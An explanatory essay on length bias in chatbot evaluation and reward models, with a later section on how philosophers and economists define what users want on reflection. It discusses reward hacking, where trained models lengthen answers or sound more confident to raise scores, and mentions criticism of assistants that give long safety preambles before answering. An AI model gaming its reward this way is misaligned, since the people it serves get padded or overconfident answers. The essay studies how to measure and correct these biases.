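Here β measures how much judges reward extra length when quality is equal. Suppose A and B are equally good, A is one unit longer, and β is 0.5. A then wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes. Setting the length term to zero gives 50%, as expected for two equally good answers.

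Correcting for length can also change which answer wins. If B is better by 0.3, A still gets 55% of the votes (σ(−0.3 + 0.5)) because it is longer. Without the length term, A would get 43%.

Nobody can observe quality directly, so the regression estimates one overall strength for each model from all its contests. It can separate strength from length because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from contest to contest. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the estimate of β goes up.

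AlpacaEval's *length-controlled win rate* applies this idea to an AI judge. Researchers fit a model that predicts GPT-4's choices partly from length, then remove the length term and predict the choices again. Hu and colleagues report that the corrected scores depend less on whether a model is concise or wordy and agree better with human preferences. The closer agreement suggests GPT-4 had been giving length more weight than people do. Hu and colleagues instead propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

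Chatbot Arena introduced *style control* for human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, measures the length difference as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then rescales it. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens the difference is about 0.02, but between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The regression also includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

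Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one rescaled unit longer than an equally good rival would therefore win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

A small advantage in each vote can still move a model a long way in a crowded ranking. These were some of the changes in 2024:

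| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, but the problem remains. When Scale AI controlled for length in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. These two models wrote the longest answers in the contest.

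LMSYS acknowledges that the method can't account for anything that makes an answer both longer and better, such as showing the reasoning behind a solution. The regression may attribute some of what voters liked about the reasoning to length, and subtract it from the model's score.

In Scale AI's regression, users preferred answers that took longer to load, and the company speculated that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this more reliably with votes from compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture. When a provider's servers were busy, the same model took longer to write an answer of the same length, for reasons unrelated to its content. The researchers detected no increase in votes for these slower answers. The preference Scale AI found may therefore reflect something else about slow answers,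 and a coefficient for length could mislead in the same way.

Style control is now a normal part of public rankings. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the company's ranking model. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the scores, lists it as the text ranking's default view in October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

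Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary conversations with one chatbot, 10% of which it turns into contests between two. These conversations bring in longer and harder requests, but they also introduce a bias towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for this bias too. Since July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company has also ranked models using reward models that it built from millions of users' preferences.

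### Signs that users want less

While voters were favouring long answers, OpenAI was making ChatGPT's answers shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that a February update put the most important information first in answers to requests for advice. OpenAI wanted the next version to give fewer excessively long answers, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI makes GPT-5.3 Instant the standard in ChatGPT*, which says that people had criticized earlier models for giving long safety explanations before the answer. In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced "tighter" answers with less verbosity and formatting.

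OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) describes a model that gives direct answers to quick questions and fuller ones for planning, research and writing. In its example, a user asks whether they can cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model's reply is about 175 words and covers rain, wind, temperature, sea mist and what to wear. The newer model's reply is about 70 words and tells the rider that they will probably stay dry but will face a headwind and should bring a light layer.

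Someone about to ride a bicycle doesn't need most of what the newer model leaves out. But the longer reply also included a warning about high surf and rip currents, in case the rider planned to stay at the beach. The rider hadn't asked about these, and the shorter reply doesn't mention them.

OpenAI has been shortening answers, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* describes an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that makes its answers to complicated requests with several conditions more complete. The August release also gave paying users a slider that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, not how much it writes.

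These changes are only indirect evidence of what users want. OpenAI's announcements don't include figures on how many people found the old answers too long, and shorter answers are also cheaper to produce. The company may partly have been correcting for how long its own models' answers had become. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that answers to benchmark questions grow about 2.2-fold a year in models that don't reason at length before answering, and about fivefold in models that do. People who preferred 192-word answers to 160-word ones might still object to 800 words.

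Chen and colleagues offer evidence from actual use, though it concerns waiting time, not length. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. In nearly 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, people were also less likely to continue when busy servers slowed the reply. So users respond to how long an answer takes. Longer answers usually take more time to arrive and to read, but unlike answers that are merely slow, they also contain more.

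A direct test would be to randomly give users either a longer or a shorter answer to the same kind of request, then track what they do next. OpenAI, which counts a billion users a week, could easily run one and may have done so without publishing the results.

### Why voters and users can want different things

Voters may prefer long answers and users short ones without either group being mistaken, because voters compare two answers while users see only one. A voter who sees both cycling replies will notice that only the longer one warns about rip currents, and will count that in its favour. A cyclist who sees only the short reply won't know that it left out a warning.

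Extra reading is also a bigger burden for the cyclist than for a paid rater. The developer pays the rater to read carefully, while the cyclist wants to know whether to take a raincoat, and every extra sentence delays the ride.

Comparisons also can't detect a fault that both answers share. If each answer is 300 words too long, the length difference in the formula is zero, and the vote depends on something else. Chen and colleagues make the same point about waiting. A delay that slows both answers doesn't affect which one wins, but it may still lead users to stop asking questions. A site could therefore collect millions of votes on answers that nearly everyone found too long and never learn of the problem.

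Even the reasons voters give can be misleading. When someone on compar:IA entered a prompt the site had seen before, it sometimes showed a stored answer all at once, while new answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that the site had shown both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. When it appeared all at once, voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often, and complete less often. So a complaint that an answer is incomplete doesn't always mean it needs more text.

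A momentary preference can therefore mean at least two things. It can be the answer someone picks from two, which on average is the longer one. It can also be the answer that suits someone who gets only one and is busy. For a quick question, that is probably often the shorter one, although the evidence for this is less direct. The same person could vote for the 175-word cycling reply during a quiet lunch break and be happier with the 70-word one at half past five. We can't tell from either choice which reply they would want to have read if they got to the beach and decided to swim.

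## How training turns ratings into long or short answers

People who compare two answers choose the longer one somewhat more often, but a model trained on their choices can end up writing long answers nearly every time. The reward model exaggerates the preference when it learns to predict their choices, and the training that follows exaggerates it again.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

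Predicting which answer a person will choose is hard because the reward model must use the text alone to identify the more accurate or useful answer, and it has limited examples to learn from. Length is much easier to detect. In the WebGPT data, always picking the longer answer matches people's choices 55.7% of the time. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the same data matched them 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better. Its scores also followed length closely, with an average correlation of 0.72 (where 1 is a perfect match) among eight answers to the same question.

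Singhal and colleagues then looked at how far apart the reward model scored the two answers in each pair during training. On most pairs, the scores were almost equal. When they differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in the cases the model got wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of *reward hacking* (raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure), suggests that this keeps happening because a single number can represent length more easily than a subtle quality such as conciseness, so length gets too much weight.

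The next step is to optimize the assistant against these scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution to that trade-off has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / λ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one, the two are equally good, and 56% of raters prefer the long one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the long answer a lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points. With λ at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the long answer becomes about 400 times as likely as the short one, so the new model gives it more than 99% of the time. Tripling λ to 0.12 only lowers that share to 88%.

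The example shows why a preference held by a slight majority of raters can become a model's fixed habit. Nothing in the algorithm preserves the preference of the other 44%. The example is simplified, since real training stops short of the ideal solution and a real model chooses among far more than two answers.

### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model is long out of date, but the experiment separates the effect of length from other improvements unusually clearly. They ran it on WebGPT and two other sets of preference data, Stack and RLCD. Stack contains answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately worse one.

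| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

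The third row comes from grouping answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and comparing scores before and after training within each group. If training had made answers of a given length better, the scores within the groups would have risen. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers.

The 2% is a rough estimate because the answers before and after training differed so much in length that few groups contained both. When the researchers raised λ to keep the new model closer to the old one, the share not due to length rose to 15%. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already near the maximum length and could not get much longer.

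They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Under a reward formula based only on length, with WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, any 156-token answer scores 1 and any 78-token answer scores 0.5, whether or not it is true. Models trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the real reward model did.

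The judges in these contests were OpenAI models standing in for people, and such models can favour longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model rules out repetition and other nonsense, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of the time.

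So the extra length was not all padding, and training for length probably made some answers more informative. More troublingly, a reward model trained on thousands of human judgements did hardly better than a formula that counts tokens.

Attempts to stop answers from growing during training had limited success. The researchers tried a larger λ, a length penalty and discarding very long answers. Answers still got longer than the starting model's in every run that worked, and several runs failed to learn at all. Balancing the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often worked better. Answers fell to 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. But the same change left the WebGPT reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, and RLCD's reward model still strongly favoured longer answers.

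### Subtracting points for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed number of points per word. Suppose a reward model's score equals the answer's true quality plus 0.004 points for each word, and it scores three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Quality | Words | No penalty | Penalty of 0.004 | Penalty of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 100 | 3.4 | 3.0 | **2.8** |
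| Fuller | 3.2 | 300 | 4.4 | **3.2** | 2.6 |
| Padded | 2.9 | 500 | **4.9** | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer scores highest although it is the worst. A penalty of 0.004 exactly cancels the bias and ranks the answers correctly. At 0.006, the short answer outscores the better, fuller one by 2.8 to 2.6.

The best answer wins with any penalty between 0.0025 and 0.005, so the developer has some room for error. But the range depends on the answers. If the fuller answer had a quality of 3.05, a penalty above 0.00425 would be too high. The developer also can't look up the right value, because nobody observes quality directly.

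Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that subtracting a length penalty also lets a model gain points by being brief even when its answer is bad. With a penalty of 0.006, a five-word reply of quality 2.7 would score 2.69 and beat the fuller answer. At every penalty strength they tested, subtraction quickly shortened the answers but also made them worse.

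They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

An answer that earns no reward now gains nothing by being short. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained this way scored 44.0% with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for ordinary training. Much of that text is the model's working, so the shorter output saves more computing than reading. The developer still has to choose α, which sets how strongly the method favors short answers. In the example above, the fuller answer scores higher if α is 1/3, and the short one does if α is 1.

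### Teaching the reward model to ignore length

Other methods are designed to correct the reward model itself. In *ODIN*, Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a reward model produce two scores, one for quality and one for length, and trained their sum to predict people's choices. They added a training term that pushed the length score to correlate with length as closely as possible and the quality score not to correlate with it at all. They then trained the assistant on the quality score alone.

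The correlation between the remaining score and length fell to about zero (−0.03), while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the reward model was still much more accurate when people had preferred the longer answer (82%) than when they had preferred the shorter one (45%). That 45% was up from 39% for an ordinary reward model, but still worse than guessing.

Eight college students then compared answers of similar average length from assistants trained with *ODIN* and assistants trained with a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* answers, by a wider margin when the answers were longer. The students had instructions to consider directness and brevity, so their preference is some evidence that the *ODIN* answers had less padding, but weaker evidence of what people would choose unprompted.

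*ODIN* and the simple penalty both treat the effect of length as linear, so that the 400th word adds as much to the score as the 40th. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this assumption by training a small model to predict an ordinary reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word that is right for short answers would therefore be too harsh on long ones.

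Their method, FiMi-RM, trains the reward model to predict people's choices while removing any correlation with this curve. Training alternates between the two models, so the small one can detect whatever bias remains. The researchers compared FiMi-RM with the other remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each reward model picked the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared those picks with the starting model's answers.

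| Reward model | Right when people chose the longer answer | Right when people chose the shorter answer | Right overall | Length of its picks (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 148 | 68.3% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 144 | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 115 | 71.4% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 125 | 72.6% |

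FiMi-RM comes closest to treating the two groups of people equally. But the reward models predict people's choices with almost identical overall accuracy, even though the answers the ordinary reward model picked were nearly 30% longer than those *ODIN* picked. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer any of them, but would get a noticeably different assistant depending on which one they used.

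The most direct way to test for length bias is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers by adding or removing filler and repetition. They counted a pair of answers as length-biased if a reward model first scored the longer answer higher, but reversed that ranking in more than half of the comparisons after the lengths changed. By this measure, 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs were length-biased. The researchers had chosen pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was clearly longer, so the share among all pairs would probably be lower.

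For each biased pair, the researchers reversed the original choice by training the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also added pairs of equally long answers, one with worse content, to train the model to respond to content. An assistant trained with the new reward model wrote answers about 45% shorter, and its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 19% to 37%. Its ordinary win rate also rose, from 28% to 33%.

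The reward model's results are less impressive. When people had preferred a much shorter answer, it scored that answer higher 49% of the time, up from 25% but no better than chance. On the chat section of a general benchmark, its accuracy fell from 72% to 49%. Its average over all sections was only 51%, though Kim and colleagues emphasize that this was a slight increase.

The method also depends on what counts as the same content. Removing a repeated sentence preserves the meaning, but a beginner may need the repetition to understand the point. A reward model trained this way learns to give no credit for it.

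### Newer reward models that penalize length

The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* suggests that developers can create the opposite bias if they push too hard against length bias. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words). It then rewrote the correct solution at greater length (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

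| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The AllenAI model chose the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was short and 44% of the time when the correct one was long. A correct solution that uses 477 words when 171 would do can reasonably get a lower score, but it should still score higher than a wrong one.

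The developers of the four newer models selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers attribute the reversal to this. That is plausible, but the researchers did not train the same model with and without the selection, so they can't rule out other causes.

Their repair changes the numbers the reward model computes internally as it processes an answer. They average these numbers over long correct solutions and over short correct ones, take the difference, and remove that component from the numbers for every answer before the model scores it. This helped all four newer models, though Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was too small to be statistically reliable. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

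Removing length bias had a different effect on the older reward model, whose accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The model apparently couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones, which removing the bias can't fix, and had scored well only because it favoured the longer solution, which in this test happened to be correct.

### When the bias moves somewhere else

A penalty can also correct length by the right amount and still do harm, because length is correlated with other features of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their experiment with a small Llama model, the strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, from an average of 204 tokens to 170, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%.

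Part of the explanation may be that expressions of doubt take up words. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models already penalize these expressions. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 23 percentage points. A model that drops the phrase therefore scores higher both for sounding sure and for being shorter. This would account for the rise in confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model also got more facts wrong.

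A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts describing a personal conflict. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, presumably because disagreeing takes more explaining. In the training experiment, though, they found no significant change in how readily the model gave in to users.

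Developers can easily miss these side effects. They usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training then produces new answers and favours those the corrected model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed set can always distinguish a real repair from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same reward model and correction succeed with one starting model and fail with another.

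They also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. After the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same question, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. The average correlation between length and score over all questions together fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but that figure also includes differences between questions, which don't matter when a model chooses what to reply.

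Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere, and that none had measured whether the trained model became more confident. They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models and measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their quality.

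### What a corrected score measures

If a developer removed length bias perfectly and without side effects, the score would better estimate which answer raters prefer for its content when they read it. But the correction could still favour a worse answer, because the score would measure preference in the moment.

In the earlier p-value example, the wrong answer led the correct one by 1.10 points. If the reward model also gave 0.004 points per word, the correct answer got about 0.05 points for its extra 12 words. Removing that length bias would increase the wrong answer's lead to about 1.15.

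Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer thorough explanations and that some users ask for detail outright, so it isn't clear that a perfect correction should remove all influence of length.

Such corrections also cannot show whether the student preparing for an exam needed the longer answer with the 1,000 hypotheses. That would take different evidence, such as ratings given after the exam.

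## What a person would want on reflection

A student who rates an answer after an exam at least knows whether it helped. But people want different things when they plan, when they act and when they look back, and philosophers and economists disagree about which of these wants should count. The same request can call for a longer or shorter answer depending on which wants count.

### A request the night before an exam

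Suppose a student is doing practice questions at 11:40 pm the night before a statistics exam. In one question, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. The student has to work out how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The student pastes the question into an assistant and adds, "Just the answer."

Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, and explaining why takes two more sentences. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, but 89 of the 990 healthy people do too. So only 9 of the 98 positive results are correct.

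A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what someone does. The student asked for the answer alone, read it and moved on, so her behaviour suggests that she prefers short answers. Economists find revealed preferences useful because inferring them takes only a record of choices. But many preferences could explain the same behaviour, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. She might not care about the method, or she might have solved the problem already and be checking her result. She might also not realize that the explanation is only two sentences long.

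A *stated preference* is what someone says they prefer. Suppose a student asks for "just the answer" tonight, but told the assistant in September that she wanted to understand the methods in the course. The two statements may not conflict, since one is about tonight and the other is about the whole term, but the assistant still has to decide which one applies.

Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well from them. If she knew the exam had a similar question with different numbers, she would probably want the explanation. But better information can also make a person want less. If she knew the lecturer had dropped the topic, she might not even want the answer.

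A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants the craving not to move him to act. The student may similarly want to be finished but wish she cared more about understanding. More information wouldn't resolve this conflict, because she isn't missing any facts. Another student, who takes the course only because the degree requires it, may want to be finished and be content with that desire.

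Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) addresses a difficulty with informed preference. A student who knew everything relevant would already know how to solve the problem, so she would not need an explanation. Railton asks instead what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she is now, tired and unsure of the method. *Reflective interest* is a similar but less demanding notion, because it requires only the relevant facts, not all facts.

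Her *well-being* may not depend on any of these preferences. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts of well-being include things like health, education, autonomy and social relationships, which can be good for people whether or not they want them. On such an account, understanding probability might benefit the student even if she wouldn't want to understand it on reflection. That doesn't settle how long the answer should be, because reading a longer one could take time from other things that are good for her, such as sleep.

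### Choosing for tonight and choosing for later

Experiments suggest that people's later choices differ from their plans in a consistent direction, which would mean an assistant can't treat the difference as random noise.

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, and between lottery tickets that paid out instantly and tickets for a later draw. They define a vice as an option with a small benefit now and a large drawback later, and a virtue as the reverse. People who made a series of choices all at once chose more virtues than people who made them one at a time.

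One explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever they will get immediately. When they choose several films at once, they won't watch most of them until later, so the lowbrow ones lose the advantage of being enjoyable right away. But Read and colleagues also found that people who choose several things together tend to pick a mixture. Someone might include a serious film in a set of three for variety, even if what they want now doesn't conflict with what they want later.

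In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They studied 101,545 film rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail company, over four months in 2006. For a flat monthly fee, customers could have three films at home at a time and keep them as long as they liked. They chose films in advance by adding them to a queue, but decided what to watch on the night.

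A separate group of 145 volunteers had rated how far films were "should" films, with mainly long-term benefits, or "want" films, with mainly short-term ones. Documentaries tended towards "should" and action films towards "want". Individual customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if the first one they rented was more of a "should" film than the second.

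This second effect was small. Milkman and colleagues report a 1.3% increase in reversals from a base of 12%, which would bring the rate to 13.3% at most. People might also keep a documentary longer for a good reason, such as waiting for an evening when they can concentrate. The researchers argue against this because the extra time customers kept "should" films shrank as they gained experience with the service, which wouldn't happen if waiting were the best plan.

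That is reasonable evidence that the early customers were getting something wrong, but it doesn't show which choice was the mistake. Customers may have learned to watch the documentaries they ordered, or to stop ordering ones they would never watch. Similarly, a student who asks for full explanations in September and bare answers in December might need more discipline in December or a more realistic plan in September. Read and colleagues end their abstract by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, but their experiments can't answer that question.

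### Why behaviour can mislead a well-meaning designer

Watching what users do, even over a longer period, may not show a developer what they would want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even when a company cares only about making its users happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees that guests have finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. Some guests may be delighted, while others were hoping the host would take the bowl away.

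The model describes a person looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The person has two sides. A forward-looking side decides whether to visit and when to stop, but an impulsive side sometimes moves on to the next item before the other has a chance to decide. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more.
- W is the value of what they could be doing in that time instead.
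- q is the chance, after each item, that they still want more.
- p is the chance that an item is gripping enough for the impulsive side to continue automatically.

On average, the forward-looking side wants 1/(1 − q) items, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. Once the person has had enough, the impulsive side adds another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. So if the person visits at all,

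expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the forward-looking side stays away altogether. The table shows some results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
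| More gripping | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more gripping still | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts only the items viewed can't distinguish the second row from the third. In both, people view six items instead of four, but in one they benefit more than before and in the other not at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how gripping its content is, the setting that maximizes viewing always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. Making the content any more gripping causes users who had seemed the happiest to quit suddenly, as in the last row.

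Gripping content isn't always bad for people in this model. If more gripping items are also more valuable, moderately gripping content may serve the user best. To find out, a company needs information from outside the session. It can ask people how satisfied they were and check whether longer sessions go with more satisfaction, or ask how long they had meant to stay. It can also check whether the number of visitors falls while visits get longer.

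The student's impulse is to stop early, whereas in the model the impulsive side can only make a visit longer. But her behaviour is just as ambiguous, since she may leave early because she is satisfied or has given up.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking side has the person's "actual" preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize this kind of assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. These economists then try to remove the mistakes and recover what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that people contain such an agent.

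A standard example in this debate is a cafeteria where customers tend to take the most prominent food. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. The display affected both choices, but the customer needn't have reasoned badly in either, and there may be no further fact about which food they truly prefer. The same could be true of a student who taps "Explain" when that button comes first and "Just the answer" when the order is reversed.

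The criticism is strongest in cases like these, where only the presentation differs. If the student wrongly believes the topic isn't on the exam, she has made a factual mistake, and correcting it requires no theory of an inner self. The criticism doesn't refute Frankfurt's notion either, because the student herself sides with one of her desires against the other. But it does count against concluding that she must really want the explanation now because she would have chosen it in a calmer moment.

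Sugden has argued elsewhere that economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. An assistant that followed this advice would make the explanation easy to get and let the student decide whether she wanted it.

### Whether the later self knows better

To read the explanation, the student would have to stay awake at 11:40 pm. She didn't have to make that effort when she planned in September to understand everything, and she won't have to make it in the exam, when she may wish she had read the explanation. Those two preferences therefore don't necessarily outweigh what she wants at 11:40.

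Hindsight also mixes judgement with luck. Suppose the topic has a 30% chance of being on the exam, and the student reasonably decides to skip it and sleep. She will still regret the decision 30% of the time, so one regretful rating is poor evidence that the short answer was wrong. Developers who collect hindsight feedback from many students can average out the luck, because the topic will come up for about 30% of them. But averaging won't correct the ratings if most of the students have forgotten how tired they were.

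A later preference may also be different without being better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish changes that come from learning or reasoning from those that come from drift, deliberate choice or a change in a person's way of life. If the student finds out the topic is on the exam, her new preference is better informed than her old one. If she becomes a statistician and comes to love the subject, she may wish she had read every explanation, but she wasn't making a mistake when she wanted to pass and become a nurse. An assistant could weigh the preferences a person has at every stage of life, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is hard to say how much weight each stage should get.

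The assistant may even have helped shape what a person wants on reflection. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that people's preferences change and are influenced by the AI systems they use. A student who gets bare answers for a year may decide that they are all she needs, while one who gets long explanations may come to expect them, and both might sincerely approve of their assistants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want just by checking that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

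Hindsight is still useful. When the student rates the answer in the exam, she knows what is on the paper, which she didn't know at 11:40. Her rating is valuable because it reflects that information, and an assistant can use it without giving her later judgment authority over her earlier one.

### How much she would need to know

Railton's test also depends on a fully informed self, and some philosophers doubt that there could be one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that to compare the lives open to you, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that some of this knowledge can't be combined. Nobody can know firsthand what it is like to live in a sheltered community, unaware of any other way of life, while remembering other lives. Living the lives one after another wouldn't solve the problem, because each would affect how the next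 one felt.

Connie Rosati raises another difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character affects what they notice and how they respond to it. Someone who could appreciate all the relevant information might have to be so different from the actual person that it isn't clear why the actual person should accept their verdict. In teaching, for example, anyone who knows enough statistics to see what a student is missing has probably come to like the subject, and may recommend a fuller explanation partly for that reason.

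Railton's defenders can reply that the informed self is supposed to advise the actual person, given that person's tastes and limits. That helps with Rosati's objection, though an adviser can still misjudge how a beginner feels. It doesn't answer Sobel's question of whether anyone could have the informed self's knowledge.

When an assistant is choosing the length of an answer, it is better to define reflection in a way that requires less knowledge. A person may need an impossible perspective to compare whole lives, but not to compare "about 9%" with the same answer plus two sentences of explanation. The student would need to know whether the topic is likely to come up, how long the explanation takes to read and whether she could solve the next such problem without it. She could learn all of this in a minute and still be the same person. Someone would have to decide which facts are relevant,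 though, and a teacher might choose different ones from a tired student.

### What an assistant should aim at

AI researchers face the same choice when they decide what a system should be *aligned* with, meaning what its behaviour should reliably serve. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values.

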